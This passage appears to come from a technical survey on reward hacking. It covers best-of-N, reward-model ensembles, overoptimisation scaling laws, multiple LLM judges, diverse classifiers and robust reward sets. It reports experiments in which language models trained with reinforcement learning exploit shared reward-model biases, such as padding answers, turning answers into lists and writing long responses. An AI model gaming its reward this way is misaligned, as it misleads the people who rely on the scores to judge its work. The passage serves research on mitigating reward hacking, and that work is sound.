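Many systems use a simple relative of the quantilizer called best-of-N. A language model generates N responses, and the system returns the one that a reward model scores highest. That response can do no more harm than all N together, so its expected harm is at most N times that of a single response sampled from the language model. A quantilizer with q = 1/N has the same bound but gets a higher average proxy score. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, best-of-10 averages 0.91, while sampling from the top 10% averages 0.95.

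In the three-part example, the true score of best-of-N rises from 1.3 at N = 1 to 2.6 at N = 10, then falls to −5.0 at N = 100. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites a proof that this rise and fall is inevitable for a broad class of such methods.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) calculates the most reward a model can gain under a KL penalty, which is η times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, KL(π, π₀) + KL(π₀, π). This follows because the reward equals η log(π/π₀) plus a constant when π is the best policy. Best-of-N comes close to this limit in experiments. The limit applies to whichever reward the system optimises. If that reward is a flawed proxy, the true reward falls further short of the ideal as the penalty weakens.

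Whether best-of-N is a good method depends partly on how we measure success. Earlier researchers judged it by average true reward and found it statistically suboptimal. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, instead use the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a response beats a rival. By this measure, the alternatives earlier researchers proposed are the suboptimal ones. Best-of-N is still open to reward hacking, but Sriraman and Block prove that a simple variant eliminates this problem without losing statistical efficiency.

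Another option is to adjust the base distribution. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) changes the reference model's temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its most likely responses. A lower temperature makes unusual responses rarer before the reward model ranks the responses.

Some systems add a safety filter and pick the highest-scoring response that passes it. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) examines how errors in the filter and the reward model interact. Suppose 1% of responses are unsafe and the filter misses 5% of those. Then about 1 in 2,000 accepted responses is unsafe, and the chance of at least one unsafe response among 100 accepted responses is about 5%. If the reward model scores unsafe responses highly, the system will return one about 5% of the time, roughly 100 times the rate for a single accepted response. The paper's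 remedy, coverage control, limits how much selection can amplify such mistakes after filtering.

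## Ensembles of reward models in language-model training

Quantilizers and KL penalties limit how hard a language model optimises its learned reward, while an ensemble is meant to make that reward harder to exploit. Developers train several reward models on the same human preferences and combine their scores. Since each model fits those preferences about equally well, the ensemble is a small set of candidate rewards.

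### From comparisons to overoptimisation

To train a reward model, developers show people two responses to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. The model gives each response a score r, and training adjusts the scores until the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

fits the recorded choices as well as possible. A language model then learns to write responses that score highly, or the system selects them with best-of-N.

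Repeatedly asking people whether responses are really improving is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller proxy models on the labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy while tracking the gold score. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and later fell, a Goodhart effect called overoptimisation.

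For best-of-N, the gain in gold score closely followed the formula

d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to results for up to 1,000 samples, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons both reduced the problem. Some methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that they overoptimise in a similar way.

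Collecting more comparisons increases the achievable gain only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the designers allow. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. If K is already much larger than log M, increasing it further adds no gain and risks overoptimisation.

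### Three ways to combine the scores

Most experiments with ensembles use one of three aggregation rules:

- **Mean:** the average of the members' scores.
- **Minimum:** the lowest score, as in the worst-case rule.
- **Variance penalty:** the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the level of caution. For small λ, this is close to a soft minimum with β = 2λ.

The table applies them to three invented responses, with λ = 0.5.

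| Response | Scores from five members | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Bad answer that fools one member | 5.0, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.20 | 0.10 | −0.61 |
| Bad answer that fools all five | 2.1, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 1.9 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 2.00 |

The mean ranks the answer that one member overrates above the good answer, while the other two rules rank it below. But all three rules rank the answer that every member overrates above the good answer.

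The variance penalty also has its own flaw, because it counts unusually high scores against a response. If the five members give one response scores of 5, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and all give another response a 1, the first gets 0.52 after the penalty and the second gets 1, although no member prefers the second.

The minimum and the variance penalty both have the zero-point problem, because comparisons only determine differences between scores for the same prompt. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) solves this by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero. In effect, each member's reference point is the average score of the two responses.

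### Tests with a gold reward

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) tested all three rules with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters. The language model had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The five members of each ensemble learned from the same data and differed only in the random starting weights of their final layer and the order in which they saw the data.

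Human annotators often disagree roughly a quarter of the time or more, so the researchers also ran the experiment with 25% of the gold model's labels flipped. They used up to 12,500 samples per prompt for best-of-N and usually ran reinforcement learning for 3,000 steps.

With best-of-N and the 44-million-parameter models, neither the minimum nor the variance penalty led to any overoptimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. Ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones.

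Overoptimisation was harder to eliminate in reinforcement learning. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced it, but eliminated it only when the researchers added a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

The next table shows how often responses from each ensemble's policy beat those from a policy optimised against a single member, according to the gold model. All results are for noisy labels.

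| Size of each reward model | Optimisation | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | Best-of-N | 57.7% | 58.8% | 61.3% |
| 7 million | Reinforcement learning | 50.8% | 57.9% | 59.0% |
| 44 million | Best-of-N | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| 44 million | Reinforcement learning | 60.2% | 62.2% | 63.0% |
| 1.3 billion | Best-of-N | 72.3% | 71.2% | 73.8% |
| 1.3 billion | Reinforcement learning | 56.2% | 62.9% | 63.1% |

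Under best-of-N, the plain mean provides most of the benefit. The cautious rules matter more under reinforcement learning, perhaps because the language model has more opportunity to exploit one member's errors. Coste and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained with noisy labels. The variance between members' scores grew about 2.5-fold while the language model trained on the mean, but only by about 20% with a variance penalty.

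The experiment may make ensembles look better than they are. It flips labels at random, and different members are unlikely to learn the same error from random mistakes. But human mistakes are often systematic. If annotators tend to prefer longer answers, for example, every member can learn to reward length.

### Tests with human preferences

*Helping or Herding?* used data from human annotators and reached less favourable conclusions. Its tasks were summarising Reddit posts, continuing a conversation helpfully, and summarising news articles accurately.

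Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to know which differences between ensemble members matter. At each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), they trained five language models from scratch on general text, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of text. They then turned each language model into a reward model five times, using different seeds. A "pretraining ensemble" combines five reward models that each come from a different language model, while the members of a "fine-tuning ensemble" all come from the same one.

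The 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on familiar data. On Reddit summaries, for example, the 3-billion-parameter models agreed with the human choice 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them each picked the best of the same 16 new summaries, they chose the same one only 57% of the time if they shared a pretrained model and 40% if they did not.

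Reward models built from the same pretrained model also made some of the same mistakes. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its choices an average score of 2.88. Other reward models built from the same pretrained model gave those summaries an average of 2.63, while those built from different pretrained models gave them 2.35. The gap in scores was therefore less than half as large when the models shared a pretrained model.

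The pretraining ensembles accordingly did better. The table shows how often a larger reward model scored the chosen response above one from the original language model.

| Reward from 3-billion-parameter models | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Conversations, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Fine-tuning ensemble, minimum | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| Fine-tuning ensemble, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
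| Pretraining ensemble, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |
| Pretraining ensemble, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The choice of ensemble members mattered at least as much as the aggregation rule, and the minimum was generally worse than the mean. Cautious rules did slightly better only with the smallest models on Reddit summaries, where the researchers suspect that random variation between members was a bigger problem. This may partly explain why the minimum did better for Coste and colleagues, whose reward models were mostly much smaller and were trained on noisy labels.

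Reinforcement learning could still overoptimise an ensemble. In the conversation task with the smallest reward models, weakening the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the score given by the larger model from 1.03 to −0.35 when training used a single reward model, and from 1.75 to 1.22 when it used the mean of a pretraining ensemble. The larger model was trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. A different language model, which had not been trained on that data, detected more reward hacking.

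### Errors that all members share

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for habits that the language models had picked up during reinforcement learning, and found several that ensembles did not prevent:

- **Conversations:** about half of the answers became lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data.
- **Reddit summaries:** summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the post. The human data showed only a slight preference for length and copying.
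- **News summaries:** training for accuracy produced short summaries with few numbers, which leave less room for mistakes.

The tendency to write lists resembles the CoinRun failure. Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so their frequency does not obviously explain why the reward models favoured them. A good sample of candidate rewards would include some that favour lists and some that do not. Yet training on three of the ensemble's five members separately also led to lists about half the time. Similar reward models can therefore all favour the same feature even when the training data do not determine whether it should be rewarded.

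Members of an ensemble tend to disagree near the boundary between good and bad responses, where the training data pushes their scores in different directions. Far from the data, they may all extrapolate the same way. Optimising for high scores can therefore lead to responses that all the members score incorrectly but similarly.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a mathematical account of this. Suppose member j gives a response the score

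q + c + uⱼ,

where q is the response's true quality, c is an error that all members share, and uⱼ is the member's own error. If the members' own errors are independent and there are J members, then

variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) Var(u).

Adding members to the ensemble shrinks the part of the mean's error that comes from their individual errors, but it does not change Var(c), the variance of the error they share. Disagreement among the members does not depend on c. Using the lowest score instead of the mean does not remove the shared error either, because an error that raises every score by 2 points also raises the lowest score by 2 points.

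We cannot detect the shared error c from the scores alone, because adding 1 to the quality q and subtracting 1 from c leaves every score unchanged. An excellent response that all members judge correctly can therefore get the same scores as a mediocre one that they all overrate.

Correlated errors also limit how much a large ensemble can help. If the average correlation between members' errors is ρ, J members are equivalent to only J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, five members are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones and a hundred to about 1.98.

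Afrin and Shihab use this to bound how much best-of-N overrates the response it picks. If the errors average zero and have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the expected overstatement is at most √(2v log N), where v is the variance of the mean's error. For N = 100, in units of one member's error standard deviation, the bound is 3.0 for a single member. With ρ = 0.5, it is 2.4 for five members and 2.2 for a hundred. For a hundred independent members, it is 0.3.

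Detecting an error shared by all members of an ensemble requires an outside measure of quality, such as a human check or an exact test of the answer. That measure will have errors too, and when every member is compared with it, its errors look like errors the members share. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend using two different kinds of measure, whose errors are unlikely to coincide.

*Wrong Together* (2026) shows that disagreement within an ensemble can help identify errors and still provide little safety. It studies ensembles of language models that simulate human users, which are not reward models but can share errors in the same way. Disagreement was a good guide to which estimated differences were wrong. A randomly chosen wrong estimate had higher disagreement than a randomly chosen correct one about 87% of the time. But discarding the 20% of estimates with the most disagreement only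 reduced the error rate from 63.7% to 54.8%, among the estimates that the researchers could classify as right or wrong.

### Cheaper ensembles

Five separate reward models take up five times as much memory as one, and pretraining each from scratch takes much more compute. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) describes an ensemble whose members share an encoder, the large network that turns a response into a list of features. Each member has its own linear head, a final layer that computes a weighted sum of those features. The reward is the lowest of the heads' scores.

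The researchers compared a reward model with three heads to an ensemble of three full reward models. The proxy models had 1.3 billion parameters and the gold model had 6.7 billion. Training on a single reward model led to overoptimisation. The multi-head model achieved a gold score similar to the full ensemble's and needed one pass through the training data instead of three. The reduction in resources grows with the number of members. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten heads on one encoder used about 9 gigabytes, compared with roughly 90 for ten separate models.

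However, the heads can only disagree about differences that the encoder represents. If a correct answer and a convincing false one have the same features, each head scores the two equally, whatever its weights, and taking the minimum over more heads cannot fix this. The multi-head results therefore show that the method can match an ensemble whose full-size members are also quite similar, but not that it can replace a pretraining ensemble.

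A compromise is to give each member a LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights that modifies the layers inside the shared network. *UMM-RM* (2025) reports that an earlier comparison found LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than linear heads did. But the LoRA members still start from the same pretrained model. Developers can also train members to disagree on unfamiliar inputs.

### Robust rewards and multiple judges in 2026

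*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes many of the cautious methods as replacing the learned reward r with r − λs, where s measures how uncertain the reward is for a particular response. Ensemble disagreement is one choice of s, and researchers have recently looked for alternatives to it.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a reward model that compresses each response into a small set of features relevant to human preferences, and treats responses with outlying features as possible reward hacking. This could flag an unfamiliar response even if every member of an ensemble scored it highly. But it could also flag a response that is unusually good, and may miss a familiar habit such as padding.

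In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) instead try to remove shared biases from the reward. Their model represents a reward as a combination of a few non-negative factors, which is meant to filter out misleading cues such as length and style. It also tracks uncertainty. They report much less overoptimisation.

An ensemble's minimum covers only a handful of rewards. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take the worst case over every reward that has a correlation of r with the proxy under a reference policy. All these rewards have the same mean and variance under that policy, which settles both the zero point and the units. If G is the proxy gain and χ² is the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy, then

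true gain ≥ rG − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − G²),

with gains measured in standard deviations.

This slightly improves on the earlier bound from Laidlaw and colleagues. For a quantilizer that samples from the top 10% of normally distributed proxy scores, with r = 0.9, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.50 to 0.52. In experiments in five environments, the method also had better worst-case returns than theirs.

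The guarantee does not require a list of candidates, but the true reward must have the assumed correlation with the proxy. It also applies only to policies that never do anything the reference policy would not do. For other policies, the correlation places no limit on how bad the true reward could be.

Many developers now use language models as judges instead of training a separate reward model. In the Rubrics as Rewards method, a judge scores each response against a written list of criteria, and another language model learns from the scores. Published work on this method has usually used a single judge during training and panels of judges mainly for evaluation.

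In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on medical questions, using five different judges in turn. Its score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, was 0.257 before training and ranged from 0.296 to 0.339 afterwards, depending on the judge.

Averaging the rewards from two judges did not beat using the better judge alone. Training with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone gave 0.296, DeepSeek-V3.1 alone gave 0.338, and their average gave 0.307. The result improved to 0.347 when the researchers ignored the roughly 5% of responses on which the two judges disagreed most. They replaced the reward for each of these responses with the average for its group, so that the model learned nothing from it. Taking the minimum of the two rewards or penalizing their variance would instead teach the model to avoid disputed responses.

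The best version also gave more weight to judges that were confident in their ratings, and scored 0.364 on HealthBench. It needed the judges' probabilities, so it used GPT-4o mini in place of Gemini. GPT-4o mini also graded those answers, which may have inflated the result. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the best ensemble scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406.

The judges came from different companies but shared a bias toward long answers. Before training, 4% of the model's answers reached a limit of 4,000 characters. After training with a single judge, the share was between 16% and 97% for the four judges that Liu, Harrington and colleagues list. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, a penalty for length reduced the share from 43% to 0.2% without lowering the benchmark score, but the researchers could add this penalty only because they already knew that length was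 a problem.

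## Where the candidate rewards come from

The worst-case rule guards against a harm only if at least one candidate reward penalises it. Whoever chooses the candidates therefore strongly influences what the agent does. The table shows the clutter robot's minimum scores with the original three candidates, with A and B alone, and with a fourth candidate, D, which gives every action −100 and doing nothing 0.

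| Option | A, B and C | A and B only | A, B, C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear everything | −20 | **8** | −100 |
| Clear familiar items only | 0 | 5 | −100 |
| Sweep only | **2** | 2 | −100 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | **0** |

Without C, the robot clears everything, including objects that somebody may value highly. Adding D makes it do nothing. Minimax regret leads to the same choice, because doing nothing has a maximum regret of 10, while every other option has a regret of 100 under D.

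Rules that use probabilities are less sensitive to one extreme candidate. Suppose D has probability p and we scale down the other probabilities to make room. A robot that maximises the average then does nothing only if p is above 6%, and one that uses CVaR over the worst 20% does nothing only if p is above about 0.5%.

A version of D that penalises action only in rooms with unfamiliar objects fits the training evidence perfectly, even though D itself seems easy to dismiss because the robot earned reward in training for clearing clutter. A designer therefore needs a way to find candidates like C without admitting every candidate like D.

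### Training classifiers to disagree

The simplest way to get several candidates is to train several models on the same data, but such models often make the same mistakes, as the reward-model ensembles showed. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, instead train models to differ. They developed their method, DivDis, for classifiers, but a reward that only separates success from failure is also a classifier.

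Suppose a classifier learns to tell cows from camels using labelled photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. It can classify them all correctly by using either the animal or the background. DivDis also uses unlabelled photographs from a new setting, which include cows on sand and camels on grass. It trains one network with several heads, each of which gives its own answer. All the heads are trained to match the labels on the labelled photographs and to give unrelated answers on the unlabelled ones.

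Training minimises

Σᵢ CE(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ KL(p(ŷᵢ), p(y)).

The first term, the cross-entropy, measures each head's error on the labelled data. The second, the mutual information, measures how strongly one head's answers depend on another's on the unlabelled data. The third keeps the proportions of a head's answers, p(ŷᵢ), close to the proportions the designer expects, p(y). λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights on the last two terms.

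To see why DivDis needs all three, suppose the four combinations of animal and background are equally common in the new photographs, and the first head classifies the photographs by background.

| Second head | Agreement with the first | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Also goes by the background | 100% | 0.69 |
| Gives the opposite of the first head's answer | 0% | 0.69 |
| Always answers "cow" | 50% | 0 |
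| Goes by the animal | 50% | 0 |

If training rewarded only disagreement, it would favour the head that uses the same background as the first but gives the opposite answer. The mutual information term penalises that head. The third term penalises the head that always outputs "cow", which leaves the one that recognises animals.

Lee and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a collection of bird pictures. They changed the labelled data so that waterbirds always appeared in front of water and landbirds in front of land. The table shows each method's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. Every method trained two classifiers.

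| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Better member of an ordinary ensemble, chosen with extra labels | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

Choosing between two ordinary classifiers barely helped, presumably because both had learned to rely on the background. DivDis also needs a few labels from the new setting to choose a head. With four labels, it beat two methods that used 128 to retrain a classifier.

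In another test, each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck, and in the labelled data either half was enough to predict the label. Existing methods did no better than the 50% expected from guessing, while DivDis was right more than 75% of the time. DivDis also detected tumours with 90.4% accuracy in tissue images from a hospital that was not in the labelled data, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods.

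DivDis did much worse on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. When the researchers could tune the methods with group labels, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for the best rival. Without them, DivDis still scored 55.0%, but the best rival fell to 40.6%.

The method needs unlabelled examples from the new setting, and the true and false extensions must give unrelated predictions on them. If 80% of the animals in the new photographs still appeared against their usual background, the predictions of a correct animal classifier and a correct background classifier would have a mutual information of 0.19. Training could then favour a less accurate pair of heads whose predictions were closer to independent.

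Two heads may also be too few. Lee and colleagues used 20 heads on a simple problem with points on a plane, and together these covered the range of straight boundaries that fit the labelled data. A reward for a household robot could be ambiguous in many more ways.

### Aligned AI's experiments

In *Generating multiple rewards and objectives*, Armstrong planned a similar project on rewards, which was to make an algorithm find several simple rewards, including "reach the coin", that fit CoinRun's training levels. The rewards should be independent of one another, and ideally every other possible reward would be some function of them. The two independent rewards are clear in CoinRun, but the project also aimed to define independence in general.

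*Immobile AI makes a move* proposes a harder test. An immobile robot learns to use a laser to move black cubes to the bottom right of its field of view, where another robot collects them. The first robot then becomes able to walk around. Under one extension of its reward, it goes back to its post and carries on. Under another, it turns its head so that a cube drifts towards the bottom right of its view, which satisfies the reward without moving the cube. Armstrong wanted the agent to generate both kinds of candidate, perhaps with a bonus for diversity, and to see whether it could learn to recognise and avoid the second kind.

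Aligned AI later released a set of images called HappyFaces, described in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. Each image shows a face with a word written on it. In the labelled images, smiling faces always come with "HAPPY" and other faces with "SAD", while the unlabelled images include all four combinations. An algorithm has to produce one classifier for expressions and another for text. The test is clear but easier than most real cases, because the designers know there are exactly two candidates to find.

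The company's CoinRun agent used an algorithm called ACE to generate its two candidate rewards. According to Armstrong and colleagues, the agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mainly to the right, and saved images from the first 50 time steps. ACE then compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded situations from training.

The agent therefore had to explore the new levels before it had any candidate rewards to be cautious about. Such exploration is harmless in a video game but could be dangerous for a car or a robot. Kahn (2023), in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough in AI*, reports that Armstrong had seen good progress with half as many examples. The company's goal was for a system to find the right objective the first time it encountered an unfamiliar case.

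All these results are the company's own claims, and the CoinRun paper does not explain how ACE finds the candidates. A reader who asked for technical details of an earlier demonstration by Leask, Armstrong and Gorman had been told they would appear in a forthcoming paper. Kahn cautioned that the approach still had to hold up in real-world testing.

Similar ambiguities arise in language models. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether these models learn fundamental human values or only surface-level preferences. A test like this can show which extension a model has learned, but a designer would still need another method to generate the alternatives.

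### Combining sources that conflict

Candidates can also come from different kinds of evidence about the same person. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. A reward learned from what she says will favor toast, while one learned from what she does will favor cake. At least one of these rewards is wrong, though both may have been inferred with high confidence.

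Multiplying the two probability distributions, as Bayes' rule would for independent evidence, can produce a worse estimate. Suppose one method estimates that Alice values toast 10 points more than cake, and the other estimates 10 points less, each with a normally distributed error and a standard deviation of 1. The product is centred on 0, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. The robot would conclude that Alice is almost indifferent, with less uncertainty than either original estimate had, even though both methods assign almost no probability to that conclusion.

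Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the robot to become less certain when its sources conflict, and to keep considering trade-offs between them. In another of their examples, an assistant has to book Alice a flight, and the best one depends on how much she would pay to save an hour. She said she wanted the shortest flight, which suggests a reward in which an hour of travel is as bad as spending $9, but her past choices suggest that she would pay only about $0.11.

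| Flight | Best if an hour is worth |
|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | less than $0.25 |
| $2, 5 hours | $0.25 to $1.33 |
| $6, 2 hours | $1.33 to $3 |
| $9, 1 hour | more than $3 |

If the assistant considers only the two original rewards, it will assume that either the first or the last flight is best, but Alice might well prefer one of the others.

The researchers' method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), creates each candidate in three steps:

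1. Draw a random number b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of behaviour in which a share b comes from an agent following the first reward and the rest from an agent following the second.
3. Infer a single reward that explains the whole set, as if one person had produced it.

The average behaviour under each candidate then lies between the behaviours that the two original rewards produce. If both rewards lead a robot to wash dishes with soap, so does every candidate. Following any candidate also never scores lower on the true reward than following the worse of the two originals.

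However, no MIRD candidate can lead the assistant to choose a compromise flight. The dollars and hours add up to 10 for both the $1 and the $9 flight, so any mixture of the two also averages 10, while the compromise flights total 7 and 8.

A variant called MIRD-IF solves this by first mixing the weights of individual features. It can combine the low weight on cost from one reward with the low weight on time from the other, or it can combine the two high weights. Both combinations value an hour at $1 and favour the $2 flight. When step 2 mixes choices of the $2 flight with choices of the $9 flight, step 3 can infer a reward that favours the $6 flight. But the number of combinations doubles with every feature on which the sources differ, and 20 such features give more than a million.

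MIRD-IF can also make a robot more cautious. In a small cooking environment, a robot can turn flour into either pasta or dough, and dough into either cake or toast. Both original rewards give 1 point for pasta, but one gives 3 points for cake and the other gives 3 for toast. The robot penalises actions that would make it harder to pursue one of the candidate rewards later.

With MIRD, every candidate favours cake or toast, so the robot makes dough and can then wait to learn more. With MIRD-IF, one combination gives no points to cake or toast, which makes pasta the best choice, so the robot keeps the flour. Which method is better depends on how far we trust the original rewards. Krasheninnikov and colleagues did not run experiments on the intermediate trade-offs because they expected these to matter mainly for choosing questions.

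### Every reward within a given angle

A designer can also define the set as all rewards within some distance of a proxy, instead of generating candidates one at a time. Karwowski and colleagues include every reward within an angle θ of the proxy.

In a small environment, a reward is a list of numbers, one for each combination of state and action. We can picture it as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. A policy is also a list, made up of the same action frequencies as in BROIL's linear programme. Karwowski and colleagues measure the angle between rewards after removing the parts that don't affect which policy is better. Two rewards rank all policies the same way at 0° and in reverse order at 180°. The candidates' arrows all have the same length, so no candidate dominates because of its units.

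Suppose the proxy has a length of 1, and we split a policy's frequencies into a part of length a in the proxy's direction and a part of length b at right angles to it. For θ below 90°, the policy's lowest score over the set is

a cos θ − b sin θ.

The first part, a, is what the proxy rewards. The second, b, has no effect on the proxy score but lowers the score under the worst candidate. Suppose policy X has a = 5 and b = 4, while policy Y has a = 4 and b = 1. X scores higher on the proxy, 5 to 4. If the true reward could be up to θ = 30° away from the proxy, X is guaranteed only 2.3, while Y is guaranteed 3.0. The worst-case rule switches from X to Y once θ exceeds about 18°.

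Dividing the formula by cos θ gives a − b tan θ, the proxy score minus a penalty. The researchers prove that a policy maximises this difference exactly when it maximises the worst-case score, and that training cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. The bound from Liu, Sun and Zheng for correlated proxies has the same form, with the correlation r in place of cos θ, but it measures distances under a reference policy.

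Karwowski and colleagues also give a rule for stopping ordinary training early. As training continues, each change in behaviour tends to earn less proxy reward. A step at an angle ψ to the proxy raises the proxy score by cos ψ for each unit of change. Some reward in the set will fall if ψ + θ is more than 90°, or equivalently if cos ψ is less than sin θ. So training should stop once the gain per unit of change drops below sin θ. With θ = 30°, this means stopping when a step raises the proxy score less than half as much as an equal step straight towards the proxy. If the gains keep diminishing, the stopping point has the best worst-case score of any policy along the training path.

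The study compared true and proxy rewards in grid worlds, random environments and branching trees, producing 30,400 data points. In 19.3% of the experiments, optimising the proxy raised the true reward at first and then lowered it. Early stopping prevented this every time. But it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any reward in the set would fall, even if most would still rise. The loss was smaller when the angle was small.

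The guarantee also depends on knowing how large the angle θ between the proxy and the true reward might be. If the estimate of θ is too large, the agent stops sooner than it needs to. If it is too small, early stopping may do no better than ordinary training in the worst case. Designers could estimate θ with an expensive but accurate evaluation, such as expert judgement.

This set is much broader than a short list of candidates because it includes rewards that depend on things the proxy leaves out. But those things must appear in the description of the environment. If the robot's state doesn't include whether an instrument is dusty, no reward in the set can depend on the dust.

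### Things no candidate mentions

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted by Neth in *Against Proxy Optimization*, says that a system whose objective covers only some of the variables it controls "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be highly undesirable.

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a version of this in 2020. In their model, the world has n features, such as happiness and beauty, each with a lowest possible value. Increasing any feature uses limited resources. The true value depends on all n features, but the proxy depends on only some. They proved that if optimisation settles on a state with the highest possible proxy score, every feature the proxy leaves out is at its lowest value.

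To prove this, suppose the agent has maximised the proxy while a feature the proxy omits is still above its lowest value. Lowering that feature slightly frees resources without affecting the proxy. The agent could use those resources to increase a feature the proxy includes, which would raise the proxy score, so the score wasn't at its maximum.

The same argument applies to several candidates. If none of them includes a feature, the agent can lower that feature and use the freed resources to get a little more of everything the candidates do include. This raises the score under every candidate, so it also raises the average, the minimum, the soft minimum and CVaR, and reduces every regret. None of these rules can therefore protect the missing feature.

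For example, suppose the true value is x + y + z, and the agent can reach any state in which 2ˣ + 2ʸ + 2ᶻ is at most 20 and no feature is below 0. One candidate reward is x and the other is y. Whether the agent maximises their average or their minimum, it chooses x = y ≈ 3.25 and z = 0, for a true value of about 6.5. If all three features started at 2.5, the true value has fallen from 7.5, even though both candidate rewards have risen. The highest true value the agent could have reached is about 8.2.

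Neth accepts the theorem but disputes Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument that the result is harmful. They rely on a condition called compactness, which roughly requires that, if we ignore the features' lower limits, the feasible states above any given level of true value form a bounded region. Under this condition, optimising a proxy can do arbitrarily great harm, provided some feature the proxy omits can fall far enough.

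Neth objects that this doesn't establish that the true value will fall. Suppose there are only two features, x and y, with the same kind of budget, and the proxy counts only x. Optimisation leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a true value of 4.25. The condition holds whether both features start at 3 or both start at 2, but the true value falls from 6 in the first case and rises from 4 in the second.

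Compactness also excludes any measure of value with a limit on how bad things can get. If we map the true value into the range from 0 to 1 without changing how it ranks the states, the condition fails, but optimising the proxy still leads to the same poor state. Neth finds this exclusion implausible, since a proxy can surely fail even when the possible harm is limited.

Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every state with the highest true value has at least one unmentioned feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then never reaches the best state, though it may still improve on the present one. Actual Balance holds if some unmentioned feature is above its minimum now, and every feasible state that reduces it to that minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves us worse off than when we started. In the two-feature example,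 Actual Balance holds if both features start at 3 but not if both start at 2.

All these results concern where optimisation ends up. They don't establish how soon the true value starts to fall, so limited optimisation may still be an improvement.

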